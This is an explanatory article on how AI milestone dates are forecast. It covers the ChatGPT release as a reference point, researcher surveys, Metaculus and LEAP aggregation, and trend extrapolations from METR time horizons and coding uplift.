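# Forecasting dates for AI milestones, and the use of past events such as the ChatGPT release as reference points

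## What is an AI timeline forecast, and why is ChatGPT used as a reference point?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone. Some milestones are fairly narrow, such as AI that can take over the work of a company's programmers. Others are broad, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most cognitive work, or superintelligence, which would far surpass the best human experts. To make these forecasts, academics survey AI researchers, forecasting websites pool their members' estimates, and a few specialist groups extend measured trends. Their dates for AGI range from the next few years to the middle of the century and beyond. Some writers doubt that anyone can forecast past a "singularity threshold," the point at which AI improves itself so fast that past trends no longer help predict what comes next.

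Anyone who talks about how fast AI is moving also needs a starting date. A common choice is November 30, 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. This is slightly odd because most of the technology already existed before the release.

### One date, many years

"AGI by 2033" sounds like a prediction about the year 2033. It rarely is. A forecaster who takes the question seriously has a probability for every year, with some left over for never, and the single date is shorthand for the whole spread. The usual way to report the spread is as a running total. Here is an invented forecast, of the kind someone might make at the end of 2026:

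| By the end of | Chance the milestone has happened | Chance added since the row above | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 25% | 25 points over 3 years | 8.3% |
| 2033 | 50% | 25 points over 4 years | 6.3% |
| 2045 | 75% | 25 points over 12 years | 2.1% |
| Later, or never | – | 25 points | – |

The median date is 2033, meaning the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to arrive by the end of that year. The mode, the single most likely year, is earlier. If the probability is spread evenly within each row, 2027, 2028 and 2029 tie for most likely at about 8% each, compared with about 6% for 2033. The forecaster can therefore believe both that no year is more likely than 2028 and that there is an even chance the milestone won't have arrived by the end of 2033.

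Neither number tells us the year the milestone will happen. The most likely year in the table has only a one-in-twelve chance, so a bet on it would probably lose. The average date is even less useful because it depends heavily on how late the latest dates are. If the last quarter of the probability centers on 2080, the average is about 2045, twelve years after the median. If the forecaster allows any chance that the milestone never happens, there is no average date.

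A forecast like this also changes as time passes without the milestone. Suppose it hasn't happened by the end of 2029. The forecaster removes the 25 points assigned to the period up to then and rescales the remaining 75 to add up to 100. The chance of the milestone by the end of 2033 drops from a half to a third, and the median moves from 2033 to 2039, even though she has learned only that the milestone hasn't happened yet. Anyone could have calculated this change from the original table, though it can look as if she is putting off the date to avoid being wrong.

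### What a forecaster has to spell out

The numbers in a timeline forecast mean little unless the forecaster defines the milestone, explains how to tell when it has been reached, and states her assumptions about the world in the meantime.

The wording of a milestone can shift its forecast date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research organization RAND, cites a survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outdo people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. The review also separates three targets that often share one name: AI having a capability, organizations putting it to work, and society changing as a result. Two people who disagree about when "AGI" will arrive may therefore be forecasting different things. This explains only part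 of the disagreement, because the review also found that people who work in the same organizations and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

A forecast also needs a test for whether the milestone has been reached, because not everyone can be expected to recognize AGI on sight. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalled OpenAI's early assumption that there would be one point in time that everyone agreed was AGI. "It hasn't played out like that at all," he said. A good test gives outsiders something to check. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for AI that completes a software project of several weeks on its own, which a third party could verify. Another of their indicators, AI automating more than half of AI research, is harder to verify because the companies doing the research are best placed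 to measure it.

Even a careful definition can be hard to apply. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, predicts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. It defines this as a level of AI at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. No company is likely to test this, so someone will have to judge what the company would have chosen.

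The same group's forecasts show why forecasters need to state their assumptions. Until August 2026, the group had not made clear whether its dates allowed for the possibility that a government would step in and slow AI down. Its supporting documents implied that they did, but some of its forecasters explicitly assumed that nobody would intervene. That August, the group specified that its forecasts apply only if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. It considers this more informative than guessing the likelihood of every possible slowdown. On that assumption, one of its forecasters gave the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. The forecaster had lowered these figures from a computer model's 70% and nearly 90%, which seemed too confident.

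Making a forecast conditional is reasonable, but readers who want a plain prediction need to account for the chance that the condition fails. For example, the invented forecast might mean a 50% chance of the milestone by 2033 if nobody slows things down. Say a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that nobody will, and that a slowdown would cut the chance of the milestone by 2033 to 20%. Her overall probability for 2033 should then be 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20%, or 41%, which puts her median later than 2033.

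Officials have another reason to want the conditions spelled out. Sarma and colleagues point out that a decision-maker can learn little from a bare 20% chance of an event about whether a particular action would change the odds. They would prefer conditional forecasts, such as how the dates would move under different investment or diplomatic scenarios.

### What OpenAI released in November 2022

ChatGPT began as a free web page where anyone could type a message to a language model and get a reply. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can therefore write. OpenAI (2022) presented ChatGPT as a research preview to gather feedback from users, and acknowledged in the announcement that it sometimes wrote plausible nonsense, was wordy, and tended to guess what an unclear question meant instead of asking.

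OpenAI built ChatGPT by training an existing model from its GPT-3.5 series, which finished training in early 2022, to hold a conversation. Human trainers first wrote sample dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with data from InstructGPT, an earlier model it had trained to follow written instructions. Trainers then ranked alternative replies to the same message. OpenAI used the rankings to build a second model that scores replies, adjusted the chatbot to earn higher scores, and repeated the process several times. OpenAI had already used this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, on InstructGPT.

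Developers already had access to much of this. OpenAI's first product was a programming interface, which lets other people's software send text to a model and receive text back. Through it, developers had used GPT-3, which writes text, Codex, which writes computer code, and later models that follow instructions, some of them from the GPT-3.5 series. VentureBeat's launch-day report, *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, covered the chatbot alongside another new member of that series, text-davinci-003. OpenAI's first consumer product also came before ChatGPT; it was the image generator DALL-E, as chief executive Sam Altman noted in Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’*.

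Altman has recalled that the model for ChatGPT was available through OpenAI's programming interface for about ten months before the company built the chatbot. He says OpenAI kept urging outside developers to build a dialogue product, but they wouldn't quite do it. Another explanation is that OpenAI's own rules for a long time barred developers from building most of the chatbots worth building.

ChatGPT's advantage over the models developers already had was mostly convenience, according to John Schulman, who helped make it. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), he said that its raw abilities, as measured by standard benchmarks, did not differ substantially from those of its predecessors, but that it was more accessible and usable. His colleague Liam Fedus said the team hadn't wanted to oversell it as a fundamental advance, though he added that the conversational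 training data turned out to help a great deal. These remarks are compatible, because many benchmarks of the time posed separate, self-contained questions and would have been poor at detecting improvements in conversation. A writer at O'Reilly noted that GPT-3 users had to paste in the whole history of an exchange each time, whereas ChatGPT retained it.

### How quickly people took it up

OpenAI did not expect the response to ChatGPT. Brockman told Stratechery that the company had about 200 testers before the launch and had to pay them to use it. OpenAI planned to get its servers and software working before a better model came out. When the public began using ChatGPT, he said, every system that could break did, including the login page.

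More than a million people registered for ChatGPT within five days of its release. By January 2023 the bank UBS was estimating 100 million monthly users, a figure that took TikTok about nine months and Instagram two and a half years to reach, according to The Jerusalem Post's *ChatGPT's launch changed world of artificial intelligence forever*. OpenAI prefers to count weekly users. It announced 100 million in November 2023, 200 million in August 2024, 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million that October, according to 凤凰网's anniversary article *Chatgpt发布4周年* (2026). *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) estimates that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted it by July 2025. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, and its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives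 1.2 billion as of September 29. In early December the company still reported just over 1.2 billion, more than 100 million of them paying, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

By those figures, the number of users grew eightfold in the 23 months to October 2025 and by about half in the following year. The second increase still added a very large number of people, but the total was no longer doubling every eight months. A product that already reaches a large share of the world's adults has fewer potential new users.

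The 1.2 billion figure is also imprecise. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* explains that OpenAI's published method counts signed-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie, so a person who has two accounts or clears her cookies can be counted twice. Nobody outside the company knows when it began to include signed-out visitors in its public totals, or whether it still counts the same way, so some of the growth could come from the counting. But double counting would have to be very common to change the basic picture that hundreds of millions of people use a product that did not exist in October 2022.

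### When a capability exists and when the public meets it

When ChatGPT launched, OpenAI already had its much stronger successor, GPT-4, which had finished training around August 2022. Brockman remembers being sure from his first conversation with GPT-4 that it would change the world, and he and his colleagues had come to see little but flaws in the older model. OpenAI didn't release GPT-4 to the public until March 2023, so people who tried ChatGPT in December 2022 and took it for the frontier of AI had no way of knowing that it was at least one model behind.

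Every AI system has at least two dates that could count as its arrival, the date the capability first exists, usually inside a company, and the release date, when people outside can use it. Developers may get access in between, as they did with GPT-3.5. The gap between these dates can distort our sense of how fast AI is progressing. GPT-4 was released less than four months after ChatGPT, which felt very fast at the time, but the two underlying models finished training roughly half a year apart.

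Release dates still have practical advantages. ChatGPT's is exact to the day and undisputed, while the capability dates are "early 2022" and "August or so," and outsiders know them only because the company chose to mention them. The release was also the first time that very large numbers of people outside the field knowingly used a language model, which makes it a shared reference point. Adoption studies naturally start there, and so do popular histories. The anniversary article in 凤凰网 begins its account of AI's recent progress on that day, after GPT-3 and the programming interface had come out, and counts four technological leaps since, from chat to reasoning to computer work to robots.

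A forecast can be ambiguous in the same way. A company could use an Automated Coder internally for months before anyone outside heard of it, so a forecast of "by the end of 2029" could be right about when the system was first used but wrong about when the public learned of it. The forecaster needs to say in advance which date she means.

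## How do surveys and forecasting crowds put a date on a milestone?

To get a single date from thousands of people, researchers and forecasting platforms have to define the milestone in the wording of a question and then combine the answers. The wording and the method of combining answers can each move the date by decades.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers in this way since 2016. The two distant dates that Sarma and colleagues cited, 2047 and 2116, come from its October 2023 survey, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). The first date is for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second is for full automation of labor (FAOL), when machines could carry out every occupation better and more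 cheaply than people. For both, AI Impacts told respondents to consider when this would become feasible, not when anyone would adopt it, and to disregard work, such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage.

### From three answers to one curve

AI Impacts tried to write to everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in a preprint of the paper that they collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066. Of those addresses, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people (15%) replied. The invitation was deliberately vague about the subject. It offered $50 because payment had substantially raised the response rate in a trial mailing.

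To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave each person a random selection of the questions. HLMI went to 1,714 people and FAOL to 774. Half of the respondents got the timing questions in a "fixed-probabilities" form: in how many years will the milestone have a 10% chance of having happened, then 50%, then 90%? The other half got a "fixed-years" form: how likely is it within 10 years, 20 years and 50 years? (For HLMI the last figure is 40 years, a slip in an early wave that AI Impacts has kept for consistency.)

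The two forms give different curves, even though they measure the same beliefs and should match. People who named years gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 17 years, while people who named probabilities gave it an even chance within 34. The fixed-years form, in which people name probabilities, has produced later dates in every wave. Nobody knows which form is closer to the truth, and AI Impacts gives them equal weight.

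Three points do not give a forecast for every year, so AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to them. Its density t years after the survey is t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) · θ^k), where k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it out in time, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. For each respondent, a program looks for the k and θ that minimize the squared differences between the curve's probabilities and the respondent's own.

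A respondent might give HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50, which are the median survey answers. A gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 passes within three years of each point. It also gives probabilities the respondent didn't state, such as a 69% chance by year 30.

Other answers fit badly, since a curve with two adjustable numbers cannot in general pass through three points. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 data, found extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers. In one example from the paper, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that match all three points exactly, the combined forecast hardly changed. A more basic limitation is that every gamma curve eventually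 reaches 100%, so it cannot represent the view that the milestone may never happen.

AI Impacts averages the researchers' individual probability curves year by year. If three researchers give 2050 a 0%, 60% and 90% chance, the combined forecast for 2050 is 50%. The headline date is the first year in which this average reaches 50%.

Averaging the years would not give a useful date. AI Impacts records "never" as 100 million years, which makes the mean answer for an even chance of FAOL about 784,000 years. Taking the median probability for each year is a credible alternative, and in the example it would give 60% instead of 50%, because the median doesn't depend on how far the doubter is from everyone else.

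The choice between mean and median has a large effect on FAOL dates because opinion is polarized. Adamczewski found that the probabilities respondents' curves give for 2080 and 2100 form one big cluster near zero and another near 100%. The mean, which passes 50% in 2116, therefore does not describe what a typical researcher believes, and the low probabilities from doubters keep it below 80% until 2843. Respondents did not seem to realize how far apart they were on these questions. When AI Impacts asked some of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, only 10% said "a lot."

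### Why are the two dates 69 years apart?

If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every occupation, so FAOL should come at about the same time as HLMI or sooner. But researchers put FAOL 69 years later.

The mathematics is not to blame, because the gap is already there in the raw answers. These are the median replies in Adamczewski's reanalysis:

| What respondents had to supply | HLMI (every task) | FAOL (every occupation) |
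|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

Fitting and averaging widen the gap from 50 years to 69. The gap has exceeded 60 years in all three published waves. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 wave, put a 50% chance of FAOL 122 years away.

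Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the HLMI and FAOL forecasts differ. They point out that the questions differed in more than their definitions. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption," so people answering about FAOL may have allowed for wars and other catastrophes.

The published curves allow a rough test of this. The FAOL curve reaches 20% in 2051, by which time the HLMI curve has passed 50%. For disruption alone to explain that gap, respondents would have to think there is at least a 60% chance of a disruption before 2051 that keeps automation from arriving by then. The survey didn't include a question about this, but that would be a very bleak view, so disruption probably explains only part of the gap.

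The questions also differ in what respondents had just been thinking about. Before the FAOL question, they had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about a job that is especially hard to automate may well give a later date than someone who reads "every task" without a particular job in mind.

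If this is the explanation, 2116 isn't necessarily the mistaken answer. Both milestones require machines to master the hardest item on the list, and the FAOL respondents are the ones who had thought about that item. However, AI Impacts also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. Extending that pace gave a median of 19 years to reach human level, much closer to the HLMI answer than to the FAOL one. But each researcher was extrapolating a single area, which should reach human level before all areas do.

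The 2024 preprint also suggests that people may think of occupations as physical work and of tasks as computer work. The rest of the survey gives this little support. When respondents named the jobs likely to go last, they most often chose ones in computing and mathematics, followed by science, healthcare, management and the arts. They also expected that within 17 years AI would be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house, so manual work alone is unlikely to explain why they put FAOL in the next century.

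The second explanation is that people read "full automation of labor" as a prediction that employers will replace everyone, despite being told to ignore adoption. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake when they describe the FAOL estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which the question's wording rules out. Language models drafted most of that review and human researchers checked it, but the error remained. A respondent completing the survey in a quarter of an hour could surely make the same mistake.

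An experiment would be more informative than any ranking of mine, and it would be simple to run. The survey could ask a random half of the respondents about particular jobs before asking about HLMI, and could also vary whether the sentence about disruption is included. Until then, neither year is a reliable measure of what AI researchers think.

Adamczewski suggests pooling the answers to both questions, which, with median aggregation, gives 2073. One reason is that the earlier date, for HLMI, was becoming the survey's result through repetition. Of 20 papers he checked that cite the survey, six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both, and none gave only the FAOL date. Pooling prevents this kind of selection, but 2073 is a compromise between two conflicting sets of answers, and there is no particular reason to think it is right. His other suggestion, to report a range, is easier to accept.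 The pooled forecast gives automation a 20% chance of being feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range still hides a lot of disagreement, since the middle half of respondents put the chance by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

The dates still cited as the opinion of AI researchers are also more than three years old, because the results of the survey's 2024 wave do not appear to have come out. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on its methods, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote that she had run that wave and that its results were "coming soon."

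### How Metaculus combines a crowd

Metaculus is a forecasting website that anyone can join. Users can revise their forecasts at any time, so its forecasts are far more current than a survey's. For a question about a date, each user shapes a whole probability curve, so nobody has to reconstruct one from three numbers.

The site's standard method of combining these curves keeps only the latest forecast from each person and ranks the forecasts from oldest to newest. The forecast in position n gets a weight proportional to e^√n, and the "community prediction" is the weighted average of all the curves. On a question with 1,900 forecasters, the newest 60 or so forecasts carry half the total weight. The community date can therefore respond quickly to news, but a few dozen active users can largely determine it.

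Two of the site's questions, both open since 2020, have become standard references for AGI. One asks about "weakly general" AI and the other about "general" AI. In each case a single system has to pass four tests, and somebody has to announce it publicly:

| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Passes for human in a typed conversation, at the standard of the Loebner Prize's silver award | Passes for human over two hours with expert questioners, who can also send images and audio |
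| Knowledge and reasoning | Scores 90% on hard questions about what a pronoun refers to | Scores at least 75% in every subject of a broad question set, and 90% on average |
| Mathematics or programming | Beats three-quarters of students on the SAT mathematics section, having trained on fewer than ten SAT papers | Solves 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Game or robot | Explores all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Puts together a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car by following the instructions |

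The model car test requires robotics, so "general" AI here is quite a different milestone from AGI defined by cognitive work. A system could run a software company and still fail the Metaculus test because its robotic hands weren't good enough. A system might also pass all four tests, none of which requires it to do a job, and still be unreliable on a project lasting months.

In late October 2026, about 1,800 forecasters on Metaculus gave a median date of September 3, 2027 for weakly general AI, with the middle half of the probability between September 23, 2026 and November 1, 2029. For general AI, about 1,900 forecasters gave a median of November 8, 2030, with the middle half of the probability between March 26, 2028 and October 2036. Metaculus had not marked either question as resolved.

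In the first of those forecasts, a quarter of the probability lay before September 23, 2026, a date that had already passed. Some of it may belong to people who haven't updated their forecasts, although the weighting should limit their influence. Other users may have believed that a system had already met the criteria and been waiting for official confirmation. That confirmation is difficult to get because the Loebner contest last took place in 2019, and it is hard to establish that a modern language model, trained on a large part of the internet, has seen fewer than ten SAT papers. The resolution date could therefore depend as much on whether someone runs the tests, and on how strictly Metaculus reads them, as on what AI can do.

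### An expert panel and its conditional dates

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, is meant to combine a survey's control over who answers with a forecasting site's regular updates. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in June 2025 and asks AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists new questions every month. It also asks the general public and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts, the same questions. Most of the superforecasters earned that label in research tournaments in the early 2010s, and others earned it on Good Judgment Open, a forecasting site that deals mainly with geopolitics. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's first report, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote over 460,000 words to explain their answers.

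The eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, asked about AGI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. It must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. A footnote to the same article sets the bar at "top human performance" and gives no cost limit, so the full definition is the one to use.

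The institute asked panelists how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the LEAP panel would agree that such a system existed. This avoids the difficulty with the SAT papers, which is having to write a test that still makes sense decades from now. However, the answer then includes a forecast of other people's opinions. A panelist who expects AGI in 2045, followed by five years of argument about whether it counts, should answer 2050.

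The median expert gave an 80% chance that the majority would agree before 2100. The institute then asked when this would happen, assuming it did. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median year was 2047.

These medians are conditional on the event happening, so they are not comparable with an ordinary median such as Metaculus's November 2030. Panelists must exclude every future in which agreement on AGI comes after 2099 or never, and then find the median of what remains. Someone who thought there was only a 1% chance of AGI this century could still answer 2050 without contradicting themselves.

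To get back to an ordinary forecast, multiply each conditional probability by the 80%:

| By the end of | Experts' chance, if it happens before 2100 | Ordinary chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

By this reckoning, the experts give AGI only a 40% chance by 2050. The ordinary chance reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065, and linear interpolation gives a date of about 2057. This calculation is approximate because the expert with the median probability and the expert with the median year are probably different people. Superforecasters give AGI about a 40% chance by 2047, so their ordinary median must also be later than 2047.

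The panel's experts and the Metaculus crowd still differ by some 27 years on what both call general AI. The definitions must account for some of the difference. LEAP requires AI to beat very good professionals in every office job, at a limited price and to the satisfaction of a majority of experts, whereas Metaculus requires it to pass four specific tests, one of them with a robot. Neither milestone includes the other, so one date can't be converted into the other. The forecasters differ too, and nobody has published a comparison that puts the Metaculus questions to the LEAP panel.

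### Who answers, and why they bother

The AI Impacts survey had a response rate of 15% among researchers with working addresses, compared with 21% in 2016 and 17% in 2022. Grace writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that this is normal for a survey of its size, and that a similarly large survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a 4% response rate. A better reply is that a low response rate biases the results only if the people who don't reply have different opinions, and AI Impacts looked for signs of that. Women answered about two-thirds as often as the average invitee. People who took their first degree in Asia answered 84% as often as average, and those who did answer expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than other respondents, so correcting for their underrepresentation would make the forecast date slightly earlier. But AI Impacts could check only characteristics it could look up, which don't include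 the timelines of people who didn't reply.

Critics also suspect that surveys attract enthusiasts, and an older survey shows how this can happen. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups for the year by which there would be an even chance that AI could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). People who had attended conferences devoted to AGI responded at a rate of 65%, and their median answer was 2040. Among the hundred most cited AI authors, the response rate was 29% and the median was 2050. The medians for the other two groups were 2048 and 2050. Because 72 of the 170 replies came from the AGI conference groups, the overall median was 2040 too.

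To reduce this danger, AI Impacts invites all the authors at its chosen venues and keeps the invitation vague. Only 7.6% of its 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. This suggests that enthusiasts for the topic did not dominate the sample, but it also means that the headline dates come mostly from people who have given the question little thought. People who choose a career in AI also probably expect the field to succeed, and no invitation can correct for that.

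The superforecasters on the LEAP panel, who earned their reputation by being right about other subjects, give a conditional date for AGI three years earlier than the experts' date. If professional enthusiasm were pulling the experts' dates forward by much, we would expect the superforecasters' date to be later. Still, a good record on elections and wars over the next year or so may not carry over to technology in the 2040s. Even a good record on AI may not help much. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on short-range questions as people who expected it later.

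Grace and colleagues admit that AI researchers have no such record, and add that the large effects of wording are evidence against trusting the exact numbers. Some answers were also careless. In 2023, 196 participants gave probabilities that fell as the deadline moved further away, which is logically inconsistent, and AI Impacts had to remove those answers. The defense of the survey is that the average of many poor guesses can be surprisingly good, and that governments will act on somebody's guess in any case. Grace argues that informed guesses made openly are better than the unstated guesses of whoever is making policy. That is a fair reason to run the survey, but it does not make 2047 any more reliable, and Grace herself says the forecasts are rough estimates.

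Incentives are weakest for the most distant questions. When Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) opened, its scheduled resolution date was December 24, 2199. A user who puts AGI in the 22nd century won't live to get credit for being right, and a LEAP panelist who is wrong about 2090 will face few consequences. The problem is smaller than it looks, because a question resolves when the event happens. The community median for the Metaculus question is in 2030, so most of its active users can expect to see how they did. But people who expect AGI late have much less reason to keep their forecasts up to date than people who expect a result within a few years, and the weighting then reduces the influence of those late forecasts on the community date.

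LEAP partly gets around this problem by mixing distant questions with near ones, such as how long a software task AI could complete by the end of 2026. This gives panelists who want to look competent a reason to take the survey seriously, even if no one will ever check their answers for 2065. Metaculus attracts fewer forecasters to questions about what happens after AGI. By late October 2026, 1,900 people had forecast when general AI would arrive, but only 18 had forecast the average income of biological humans five years after its arrival.

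## How do trend models turn measurements into a date?

People who answer a survey don't have to explain where their dates came from. People who build a trend model do, and most of them follow the same recipe. They choose a quantity that someone can measure, estimate how fast it is growing, decide what value would count as the milestone, and solve for the date. If the quantity is Q today, doubles every T months and has to reach Q*, then

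months to wait = T × log₂(Q* / Q)

The logarithm counts the doublings. A 64-fold increase takes six of them, so at four months each the milestone is two years away.

The arithmetic is easy, but measurements of Q may be poor, T may change, and Q* is usually a guess because the milestone hasn't been reached yet.

### Brains as a yardstick

For a long time, trend models tracked computing power and based their target on the human brain. In her 2020 "biological anchors" report, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a human brain. She also accounted for better algorithms. A method that gets the same result from half the computation has the same effect as doubling the hardware, so forecasters combine hardware and algorithmic gains into one measure called "effective compute." Her median date was 2050 for transformative AI, which she defined as AI with at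 least the impact of the Industrial Revolution.

Tom Davidson later built a model that kept Cotra's target but allowed for AI speeding up AI research. With the settings he chose, it gave 2040 for AGI. With newer figures for computing power and algorithms, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). By then the group had stopped using the brain as a target because it thought AI's performance on tests had become better evidence of how much effective compute the milestone would need.

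### METR's time horizon

The test it relied on came from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on two collections of tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench, and on 66 new, shorter tasks. They gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, had a horizon of around 50 minutes.

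The horizon measures how hard a task is and has little to do with how long the AI spends on it. A model with a 12-hour horizon might finish a 12-hour task in 20 minutes or fail after five minutes.

No model succeeds at everything below a certain length and fails at everything above it, so METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

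1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, each doubling of the task's length halves the odds of success. A model with a 12-hour horizon then has odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance, on three-hour tasks. Its "80% time horizon" is three hours, a quarter of the other figure, so it matters which one a forecaster is using.

Fitting a curve with two adjustable numbers can also give a better model a shorter horizon. If a model improves only on short tasks, the best-fitting curve gets steeper and may cross 50% at a shorter task length. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has pointed this out. He also understood that the people METR timed on longer tasks tended to be more skilled. He guesses that neither problem makes a huge difference.

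The newsletter Understanding AI gives this series of METR's estimates for software tasks:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (original ChatGPT) | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

In the 2025 paper, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR revised its task set in early 2026, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones, and the recent trend came out much steeper. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the revision, puts growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. How much faster the trend looks depends partly on the start date chosen.

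The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is very rough. Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the test contained few very long tasks, METR had often guessed how long those tasks take humans instead of measuring it, and the best models were already passing most of the test. The top of the interval is 12 times the bottom, which amounts to more than a year of progress if the figure doubles every four months.

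METR responded by building harder tests. Its November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that the models were weaker at work that required judgment. For example, METR had asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the results useful. This is a problem for using time horizons to forecast when AI research will be automated, because deciding what to test is a large part of research.

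### Extrapolating uplift

Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he would much rather extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, if good data on it existed. By August 2026 he and his colleagues had decided to try it with the available data. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a model that uses three inputs to estimate a date for the Automated Coder (AC), the group's milestone for AI that can take over a company's coding.

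The model tracks uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1x means AI makes no difference. An engineer who goes from 1.1x to 1.2x has doubled what she gains from AI, though her overall speed has hardly changed. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x in mid-August 2026, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20x at AC. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months, so these estimates put AC in May 2028.

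Changing one input at a time shows how much each of them matters:

| Inputs | Doublings needed | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians (2x now, 5 months, 20x at AC) | 4.25 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months | 4.25 | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 4x now | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Uplift of 1.04x now | 8.9 | April 2030 |
| AC at 32x | 5.0 | September 2028 |

The alternative values all come from the same post. A METR study of software developers had found uplifts between 1.04x and 1.2x, and Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound. METR thinks these results are too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study that might require them to work without it. At the high end, Anthropic, which makes Claude, surveyed its staff in April 2026 and got an average of 4x. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had privately estimated 1.7x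 for AI research labor as a whole, and the uplift for coding alone should be higher.

Low starting values are a particular problem for this method. An engineer could hardly tell 1.04x from 1.2x, but the model needs more than two doublings to get from a 4% gain to a 20% gain. The two ends of METR's range therefore give AC dates almost a year apart.

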